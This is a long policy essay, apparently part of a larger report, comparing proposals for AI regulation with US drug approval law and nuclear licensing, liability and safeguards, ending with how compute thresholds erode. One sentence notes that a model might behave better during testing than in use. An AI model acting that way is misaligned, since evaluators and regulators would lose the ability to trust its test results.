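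The United States left the early internet mostly alone, and it flourished. Winter and Bullock contrast this with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to anticipate the problems of home taping. The personal computer made that law mostly obsolete almost immediately. They also accept that heavy regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people breathed air pollution that cheap reactors would have prevented. If that estimate is even roughly right, restricting a technology for safety caused far more deaths than most industrial accidents have.

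Waiting for proof has also caused harm. In 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning after making a petrol additive at a New Jersey plant. A committee appointed by the US Surgeon General reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for prohibiting leaded petrol, and it called for further study. American drivers burned leaded petrol for decades, and the ban on its use in road vehicles took effect only in 1996. By then the lead had damaged the health of millions of children, none of whom could practically have sued. Waiting failed here for the reasons Shavell gave.

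Winter and Bullock think that Thierer's position, when applied to AI, tacitly depends on doubting that the technology will become very powerful. Hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, so a technology of comparable military importance will get some regulation whatever its advocates prefer. Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate well by hiring experts, gathering information and passing laws that grant flexible powers. These preparations take years, and a government that waits until the danger is obvious is likely to regulate late and badly.

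This is the most persuasive reply to the worry about the state's judgment, because it treats poor judgment as something a government can improve. It also depends on a clear warning arriving in time to act on it. In the case of the $10 billion firm, the risk would stay at 1% if the regulator had excellent staff but no power to require the precaution. A power that the regulator could use immediately on good evidence would place little burden on innovators until someone invoked it, but legislators would have to decide what evidence was good enough before the accident that might have shown them.

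## Approving medicines before sale

Drug law puts the burden of proof on the company. Before a company may sell a new medicine in the United States, it must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines, that the product is safe and that it works. The agency can keep a medicine off the market without proving that it is dangerous.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a company has a new painkiller with encouraging early results and a few unexplained cases of liver damage. If the state has to prove harm, people can buy the painkiller while scientists investigate the liver cases. If the company has to prove safety, people cannot buy it in the meantime. The burden of proof therefore determines whether the risk falls on patients who might take a harmful drug or on patients who might go without a good one.

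### From honest labels to proof

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned interstate trade in adulterated or misbranded medicines and required labels to disclose certain ingredients, such as alcohol and morphine. Sellers did not need permission to put a medicine on the market, so government chemists had to find and test bad products already on sale, and prosecutors then had to take the sellers to court. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 1916 the chemists tested Clark Stanley's snake oil liniment and found mostly mineral oil. Stanley did not contest the charges and was fined $20.

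The Act covered less than its supporters had hoped. A seller named Johnson shipped medicine from Missouri to Washington with labels that stated or implied that it cured cancer. According to the indictment, he knew this was false. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the dismissal of the charge. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes read "misbranded" to cover false statements about what was in the bottle, but not about what it could cure. He doubted that Congress had meant to settle questions on which medical opinion was divided.

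Congress amended the Act in 1912 to cover curative claims, but only if they were "false and fraudulent". Justice Charles Evans Hughes, who had dissented in *Johnson*, wrote the opinion upholding the amendment in *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States* (1915). The government had to show that the seller intended to deceive, so it could not use the amendment against a seller who sincerely believed in a worthless remedy or whose insincerity it could not prove.

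In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous industrial solvent. The company checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining stock only because the company had labelled it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, instead of a "solution".

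Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company had to submit evidence of safety before it sold a new drug. The FDA then had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180. If it did not object in time, whether because it had no concerns or was too busy to review the drug, the company could start selling.

In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor. She kept returning the application as incomplete, and each time the 60-day review period began again. In November 1961 a German doctor linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. About 10,000 such babies were born worldwide, but there were only 17 known cases in the United States.

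The 1938 Act let a company sell a new drug if the FDA did not object in time. The 1962 amendments made the company wait for the FDA's approval. They also required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug had the effect its maker claimed. This second requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative and which the FDA had already kept off the US market under the 1938 safety rule. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies' prices and claims since 1959, but his bill lacked the votes to pass until the thalidomide scandal.

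### What a company has to do

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto: the regulator requires a company to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. The veto makes the testing rules effective, because a company that tests badly cannot sell. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a rich one has to return to the agency with its next drug and has reason to behave well now. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with fines on technology firms, which the largest include in their budgets.

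The FDA's control begins long before a sale. A company can invent a molecule and test it on animals without the agency's approval, but before giving the drug to people it must submit the animal results, manufacturing details and a trial plan. The trial may start after 30 days unless the FDA stops it. An ethics committee must also approve the trial, and participants must give informed consent.

Human testing usually has three phases. Phase I tests for toxic effects in perhaps 20 to 100 people, most of them healthy. Phase II tests the drug on up to several hundred patients, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more. The FDA has traditionally wanted two convincing trials. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial in one trial. The chance of this happening in two independent trials is 0.025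 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600. Since 1997 the agency has also been able to accept a single trial with other confirmatory evidence.

The company then applies to have the drug approved for an indication, which is a stated use in particular patients at a particular dose. No drug is harmless, so the FDA considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for that use. It can approve a heart-damaging chemotherapy drug for advanced cancer, but would not approve it for headaches.

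Trials are too small to find rare injuries. If none of 3,000 participants suffers a particular injury, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Among 20 million later users, that could still mean up to about 20,000 injuries. Companies must therefore report harmful reactions after approval, and the FDA can order further studies, though companies have less reason to finish these quickly once a drug is approved. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to conduct such studies.

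If a drug turns out to be too dangerous, the FDA can withdraw approval after offering the company a hearing, although companies usually stop selling the drug themselves first. Merck did this with the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist, David Graham, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

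### What approval costs and what it prevents

In 1973 Sam Peltzman, an economist in Chicago, published the best-known criticism of the 1962 amendments. American companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman fitted a model to the earlier period that predicted the old rate would have continued, so he blamed the amendments for the whole shortfall. He then compared the value of the missing drugs with the money patients had saved by not buying useless ones, and found that patients had lost overall, by an amount equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their prescription drug spending.

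Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins replied in 1975 that Peltzman had underestimated the benefit of the 1962 law. He had inferred how useful drugs were from whether doctors kept prescribing them, which assumes that doctors find out whether a drug works. This was a good objection. The law also made the FDA review older drugs for effectiveness, and by 1984 the agency had judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective, including many that had been sold for years.

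The fall in new drugs also had other causes. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. They found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would otherwise have fallen as much as Britain's, American regulation roughly halved it. That is a large effect, but much smaller than Peltzman's method implied.

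Later research has mostly concerned how fast and how strict the FDA should be. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that allow the agency to hire more reviewers and decide sooner. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster decisions had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. This is strong evidence that delay kills people, but not evidence against requiring proof, because the fees sped up review and left the standard of evidence mostly unchanged.

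Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat argued in 2019 that using a single approval standard for all diseases is a mistake. They weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they would accept a more than 20% chance of approving a useless drug, instead of the usual 2.5%. For some milder diseases, they thought 2.5% was too lenient.

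None of these estimates fully captures deterrence. Companies abandon many drugs because they expect them to fail, and nobody can count the injuries those drugs would have caused. Even so, Peltzman's basic criticism has held up well, because the FDA is as prone as any regulator to the bias towards refusal that Thierer described.

### Patients who want unapproved drugs

Courts have refused to exempt patients from drug approval rules. In *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), terminally ill cancer patients wanted Laetrile, a substance made from apricot stones, and argued that safety and effectiveness standards had no meaning for people who were dying. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument because Congress had made no exception for the terminally ill, and because a drug is unsafe even for a dying patient if it shortens life or replaces a treatment that might work. The Court interpreted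 only the statute and did not decide whether the Constitution protected the patients' access to the drug.

The Abigail Alliance claimed that terminally ill patients with no approved options left had a constitutional right to buy drugs that had passed Phase I. Frank Burroughs founded the group after his daughter Abigail, a 21-year-old student, died of cancer in 2001 without getting the experimental drugs her doctor had recommended. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the group in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs* (2006), in an opinion by Judge Rogers. The full court reversed the panel in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007). By eight votes to two, as FDA Law Blog reported, it found no fundamental right "deeply rooted" in the nation's history. The FDA's policy therefore faced only rational-basis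 review, which it easily passed.

*Judge Rogers’ Abigail Alliance Dissent*, a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces Rogers's complaint that the majority had misdescribed the right at stake. The majority had looked for a tradition of access to experimental drugs and found none. She thought the right was the much older one of trying to save one's own life, which the common law recognises in self-defence and in its rules against obstructing a rescue. On this view, the state needed a compelling reason to keep a dying person from a drug that might save them.

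The outcome of a case like this depends on how abstractly the court describes the right. Rogers's dissent had some support in precedent. The blog post *No Constitutional Right to Drugs* quotes the law professor Jessie Hill, who thought that a long line of cases, including the abortion decisions and even *Jacobson*, favoured the dissent. But *Abigail Alliance, Fundamental Rights, and the Declaration of Independence* argued that the majority was plainly right on the law, although its writer found the FDA's policy abhorrent. His reading looks safer now, because the Supreme Court asked the same kind of historical question as the *Abigail Alliance* majority when it overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022.

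Congress later gave the patients much of what they wanted. The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets people with life-threatening illnesses take some drugs without the FDA's permission once the drugs have passed Phase I, as long as the maker agrees to supply them.

The FDA also has little control over doctors. Once it has approved a drug for one use, doctors may generally prescribe it for any other, a practice called off-label prescribing. Randy Stafford and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about 21% of prescriptions for common drugs in the United States were off-label, and that nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support. So even in medicine, approval for a stated use does not confine a product to that use, and the law relies on doctors' training, the threat of losing a licence and the risk of a malpractice suit to limit how doctors prescribe.

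### The proposal for an FDA for AI

The American lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a regulator of this kind in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). The agency would sort algorithms by how dangerous and unpredictable they were, set performance standards, and require approval before the most hazardous could be sold. In testimony to the Senate in May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a licensing agency, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested one like the FDA.

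Law & Liberty's *AI's Future* gave the main objections to licensing soon afterwards. Investors would avoid companies that might fail to get a licence, and established firms would deal with the agency more easily than new ones. Officials would also be too cautious, for the same reason that drug regulators are slow. These are reasonable worries, but the article proposed relying on existing law and industry best practice while the danger remained distant, which was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now.

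In May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that the administration was considering a process that would release new AI models only once they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The June executive order set up voluntary testing and expressly created no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. That month the government used export controls against Anthropic, which shut down its newest models for 19 days.

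The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of the FDA's methods, argued that this was worse than formal approval. A drug company knows what evidence it must produce, gets reasons for a refusal and can appeal, whereas Anthropic had no published standard to meet. *What Should Be Done*, an essay from the same month, went further, claiming that even the administration did not know what would satisfy it. The episode shows how easily a government can gain a veto like the FDA's without the testing rules that make the FDA's veto tolerable.

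*He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called in October for FDA-style approval of AI. Whether such a system could work depends on whether AI shares three features that the FDA assumes medicines have: a defined use, a measurable endpoint (an outcome, such as survival, by which a trial can judge the medicine) and a stable composition.

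A general-purpose model has no defined use. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a system built for one task, such as screening tenants. An evaluator of the tenant system knows what it is for and which inputs it will receive, and can repeat someone else's test. A general-purpose model may write children's stories, draft contracts and fix software. Its evaluators have to test broad abilities such as reasoning, and scores on those tests are often poor predictors of how well it does a particular job. An AI product with one stated medical use is easier to evaluate, and the FDA has already authorised more than a thousand such devices.

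Medicine already tolerates undefined uses through off-label prescribing, but the prescriber is a trained doctor who can lose a licence, while anyone can use a chatbot. An AI model's risks can also fall on people who get nothing from it, such as the victims of a cyberattack it helped carry out, whereas a patient takes a drug's risks in the hope of benefiting.

Endpoints exist for some dangers of AI. An article in Just Security points out that the June order rejected an FDA for AI but directed officials to build a benchmark for dangerous hacking ability, which a mandatory system would need. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests publishing the threshold and keeping the tests secret. Export rules for encryption long had a public threshold, the key length that triggered a review.

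A good result on such a test proves less than a good drug trial. Participants in a trial resemble later patients, so if none of 3,000 participants suffers a particular injury, researchers can put a limit on how common it is likely to be. If 20 experts fail to get a model to help with a weapon, researchers can't put a similar limit on what millions of users will manage, because some users will try things the experts did not think of, and the first to succeed can tell the others. Carpenter and Ezell add that testers tend to look for harms they have already imagined, as banks did before 2008, when their stress tests left out a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during testing than in use.

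A tablet's composition stays the same after review, but a developer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools. Anyone can alter an open-weight model because its trained parameters are public.

### Narrower approval

The usual reply to the first problem is to test models only for a short list of catastrophic abilities, rather than for safety in general. The American AI Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in November 2026, takes this approach. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before they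 could release a model.

This makes the lack of a specified use much less of a problem, because a reviewer can assess whether a model helps people make a pathogen without knowing what its customers will do with it. Wang and colleagues prefer to regulate uses because rules for whole models tend to rely on crude measures such as computing power. They are probably right about hiring and lending, where an employer or bank can be held to account. But rules about use have little effect on someone who wants to use a model to commit mass murder, so regulating the model itself is a better way to address that danger.

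The bill addresses the stability problem by repeating the review after any "substantial modification". Regulators of medical software are moving in the same direction. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a proposal to let the FDA assess software changes on a rolling basis. Repeated review suits a company that controls its own model, but it doesn't address changes that strangers make to downloaded copies. An approval for an open-weight model would therefore have to cover any modified version they could make.

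The new proposals also differ on who bears the burden of proof. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer may release its model if the government misses the deadline, much as under the drug law of 1938. Another bill, from October, leaves the burden with the state. Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian summary of reports by Reuters and Politico, says that the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to stop a model and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework comes closest to the 1962 rule. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), high-risk systems would have to demonstrate safety in isolated government facilities and get approval before release.

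All these proposals concentrate on release, whereas drug law also regulates research. An abandoned drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but Carpenter and Ezell note that a model can cause harm before its developer releases it, because somebody may steal it. They ask whether approval should also cover large training runs or the data centres that store the resulting models. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier AI, allows for a regulator whose approval is needed to develop some products as well as to sell them. The October bill, by contrast, gives no department the power to suspend development or internal use on its own authority.

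The rules on human trials suggest a compromise. A drug company needs permission before it first gives a drug to people, even if it is years from selling it. For AI, the equivalent might be to require permission before a developer first lets a powerful model act on outside networks or gives it to its own staff for unsupervised work. Drug companies did not need such permission before 1962, and thalidomide's American distributor had sent about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors as research samples while Kelsey was still refusing to approve the drug.

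## Controlling nuclear materials

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, an American company that made plutonium in its own laboratory would have broken the law, and the plutonium would have belonged to the government. Congress has never removed so much of any other technology from private control in peacetime. Drug law, by contrast, does not restrict a company's early laboratory work.

### From state monopoly to private licences

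The 1946 Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over the wartime bomb programme from the army. The Commission took ownership of all fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, whoever had produced it, though it had to compensate private owners. Only the Commission could lawfully own plants that made such material, except for research facilities it judged too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could still mine uranium ore, but they needed a licence to transfer it once it was mined.

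The law also covered knowledge. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, quotes the law's reference to "processes and technical information of any kind". The government later used the secrecy rules in the law's successor to try to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

The government monopoly created by the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took little from private industry because the government had already paid about $2 billion to develop the technology during the war. Contractors such as General Electric and Union Carbide ran the plants for a fee and continued to do so. This limits the Act's value as a precedent for AI, because a government that took over a frontier model would be taking it from the investors who had paid for it.

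The monopoly did not last either. The Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the American programme, tested its own bomb in August 1949. Vermeer thinks sole ownership of frontier AI might prove similarly unrealistic.

In 1954 Congress let private companies build, own and run reactors under licence, because President Dwight Eisenhower wanted American industry to develop civilian nuclear power and sell it abroad. The government kept sole control of nuclear weapons. It also owned the reactor fuel and leased it to the companies until a 1964 law allowed private ownership.

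### What the licence requires

The regulator may license a reactor only if it finds that the plant will give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" and will not harm national security. The 1954 Act does not define adequate protection. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the regulator must set this minimum without considering cost, but may consider cost when deciding whether to require more. The court did not read the phrase to require zero risk, so American law resembles the German rule in the Kalkar case on this point.

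The Supreme Court left much to the regulator's judgment in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961). A group of companies led by Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast-breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. In June 1956 the Commission's advisory committee on safety reported that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The Commission still granted a construction permit two months later. It found reasonable assurance of safety for a provisional permit and postponed the final decision until the company applied to operate the plant.

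Three trade unions sued, and an appeals court set the permit aside. It thought the Commission had to settle the safety question before building started, since officials would find it hard to refuse to license a finished reactor that had cost tens of millions of dollars. The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote that the Commission had consistently read the Act as allowing two stages, that Congress knew this and had not objected, and that judges should not assume officials would be swayed by the money already spent. The company had been warned that "all its funds may go for naught". In dissent, Justice William O. Douglas called the Commission's reading of the Act "a light-hearted approach" to an extremely dangerous process.

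In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant in the finished reactor and part of the fuel melted. The accident hurt nobody, but it suggests that the advisory committee had reason to worry. Brennan's answer to the appeals court also depended on regulators being willing to deny a license to a finished plant, and an agency whose job included promoting nuclear power was badly placed to do that. Congress split the Commission in 1974 and gave its licensing work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has no duty to promote the industry.

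Judges continued to defer to the new agency. In 1983 the Supreme Court said that courts must generally be most deferential when a regulator makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In 2024 the Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, but a phrase as open as "adequate protection" still leaves most of the judgement to the agency. An AI statute with similar wording would give its regulator similar freedom. The statute could also copy the two stages, with one permit for a large training run and another for using the finished model.

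### Pooling the cost of an accident

Even with licences available, companies hesitated to build reactors because one accident could bankrupt them. In 1957 the Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers would cover only $60 million. The Price-Anderson Act of that year required reactor owners to buy the insurance they could get, added $500 million of federal money, and capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million.

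Congress later replaced most of the federal money with the industry's own. Each large site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the total is roughly $16 billion. The companies owe nothing above that, and the Act only commits Congress to consider what else to do. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978 under the lenient test it applies to economic laws.

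The American liability pool is small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, or about twelve times the size of the pool. A cap on liability also weakens the owner's reason to prevent anything worse than the capped amount. But the pool partly solves the problem of the $10 billion firm that can't pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, because it adds other companies' money to the owner's. It also gives every owner a financial reason to care how the others run their plants.

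In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, Hatz (2025) reports that the legal scholar Trout has examined this regime as a precedent for catastrophic AI accidents. A shared pool would be harder to fill for AI because there are few frontier developers. If six of them had to cover a trillion-dollar disaster equally, each would have to promise about $167 billion.

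### Peer review after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and shut off cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted. A valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier. The company that designed both reactors knew about the Ohio incident, but no clear warning reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

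The utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Its inspection teams, which include engineers on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it shares them with the companies' chief executives, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, who sits on INPO's independent advisory board, proposed the same arrangement for AI developers in the L.A. Times in September 2026. He argues that regulation has two jobs, learning about new risks and punishing firms that break rules, and that INPO succeeded by sticking to the first. Reviewers have to understand the technology, and in 1979 the people who did worked for the utilities. He suggests starting with the few large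 American developers, which control most of the frontier market, and expanding to other countries later. He expects that developers won't want to lend key staff or reveal trade secrets, so he would hire engineers who worry about safety and pay them well. He thinks Anthropic's plan to place evaluators inside companies does a similar job but lacks the same independence.

The utilities had two advantages that AI developers lack. In 1979 most of them were regional monopolies, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Pennsylvania how to run a reactor. AI developers compete for the same customers, and what a reviewer learns about a model's training could be worth billions to a rival. INPO also worked alongside a regulator, the NRC, that could close a plant. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987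 the NRC shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty, and INPO then pressed the owner's board until the company's top executives left.

Victor recognises that industries regulate themselves partly for fear that government will step in with something worse, and he writes that AI's biggest problem may be that the US government's threat to do so is no longer credible. His proposal would therefore complement a licensing law well, but it is doubtful that it could replace one. Peer review can also miss serious damage. In 2002, after more than twenty years of such reviews, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid until only a thin inner lining held back the pressure.

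### Counting the material

The NRC licenses plants in the United States, but material from a plant in any country could be used to make a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agree to declare all their nuclear material and let the agency's inspectors verify it. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspection only where they choose to.

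The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of its atoms are uranium-235. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, and within a year if it would need further enrichment.

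Inspectors audit nuclear material much as auditors check a bank's cash. The operator adds what came in to the opening stock and subtracts what went out, and inspectors compare the result with what they measure on site. If a store should hold 100 kilograms of plutonium but holds 92, the missing 8 kilograms are enough for a bomb. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits, and inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths that can pick up microscopic particles of uranium enriched beyond the declared level.

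Nuclear controls work as well as they do because of the properties of the materials. Nobody can make a nuclear explosive without plutonium or enriched uranium, and producing either takes a large and unusual plant. Both are radioactive, which helps inspectors find them. Stealing 8 kilograms of either also leaves the owner's stock 8 kilograms short, which an inventory can reveal.

Even so, the counting has limits. If a plant separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The agency also cannot count material that a state hides. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. The programme's discovery in 1991 led the agency to seek wider powers.

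A *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval carried in Russian, argues that admirers of the system give it too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their weapons programmes under American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland dropped theirs because of the cost, and Israeli air strikes destroyed those in Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to have the bomb and got it. The essay is a useful correction but underrates the inspectors' part. Washington could put pressure on a government only if it knew about the programme, and the scarcity of fissile material gave Washington time to act.

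### Chips in place of uranium

AI has no ingredient like plutonium, but it needs computing power. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to set a model's parameters. A developer needs tens of thousands of specialised chips to perform 10^26 operations in a few months. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Power use can also reveal large groups of chips, because 100,000 of them can draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city.

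*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024) describes this dependence on finite physical inputs as the one important similarity between the two technologies. It estimates that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Vermeer reaches a compatible conclusion from the history of four technologies. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on things officials could monitor, such as fissile material, test explosions and missiles, because leaked secrets could not be recovered. If AI has no comparable physical asset, he writes, the nuclear model will have limited use.

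The United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The rule has been hard to enforce. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, point to reports of large-scale smuggling, and they expect Chinese firms to eventually learn to make equivalent chips. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed advanced chips across most of the world, but it withdrew the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply.

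Horowitz and Kahn object to the whole comparison. They call the nuclear system an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them, and they deny that this is true of chips. They add that AI has uses throughout the economy and that its strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position at once. They would rather adapt existing bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

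Their point about the cartel is weaker than they claim, because nuclear technology leaked despite its bottleneck. Pakistan enriched uranium using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands in the 1970s. A bottleneck is still worth having if it delays most countries by ten years, even if it stops none of them permanently. Klyman and Piliero similarly overstate a contrast when they say that nuclear technology has a hard line between civil and military use and AI has none. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and enriching uranium for a power station takes roughly two-thirds of the work needed to enrich it for a weapon.

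The comparison fails more seriously once a developer has trained the model. A model with a trillion parameters fits on a portable drive, and a thief who copies it leaves the original in place, so an audit would find nothing missing. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who made the best-known case for controlling computing power, concede that the release of trained models has no direct nuclear parallel. They also concede that chips, which are not radioactive, are harder to detect than uranium. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, also stresses that people can copy, transfer and adapt models.

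*Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) argues that export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. The government had nevertheless just used export controls against Anthropic's models.

The owners' incentives differ too. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* describes how the American military tries to keep every warhead safe, secure and under its control, while AI companies make money by distributing their models as widely and quickly as they can. It says a model that really posed an existential threat would deserve the same custody as a warhead, but doubts whether this is possible. Custody is at least conceivable before a company releases a model, while the parameters sit in a few data centres, but nobody has custody once the company has published them.

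Many proposals for AI copy nuclear institutions, and Hatz reports that the IAEA is a frequent model. She thinks critics who reject the analogy because the technologies differ overlook its other uses. The works she reviewed also use nuclear history for concepts such as deterrence, for warnings about failed policies, and for examples of ambitious proposals that governments once took seriously. None of these uses requires AI to resemble uranium closely. She also found that researchers who compare AI with the domestic regulation of reactors were quite optimistic, and some of them want developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed level. Those rules depend on a licensed operator whom officials can inspect, and a frontier developer resembles such an operator much more than its model resembles fissile material. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*,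 a podcast on nuclear policy, also treat governing AI at home as more urgent than building international frameworks.

### How a compute threshold wears out

The IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium can stay fixed for decades because the physics of plutonium does not change. Several recent laws apply to AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that threshold is harder to keep fixed because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

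*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how quickly training becomes more efficient. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew about 2.8 times a year. The estimated halving time ranged from five to 14 months, equivalent to growth of 5.3 to 1.8 times a year. These figures cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages have improved as well, so six times a year is a reasonable high estimate.

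After three years, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would need 10^26 divided by the cube of the yearly gain. The table shows the result for a 90-day training run. It assumes Nvidia's H100 chip, which dates from 2022, performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and renting for $2 an hour.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Chips needed for 90 days | Rental cost |
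|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 32,000 | $140 million |
| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,500 | $24 million |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | $5 million |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | $640,000 |

If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a developer could reproduce today's capability after three years with one twenty-seventh of the computation, far below the threshold. If it fell sixfold each year, a small company could afford to do the same. Newer chips would lower the cost further.

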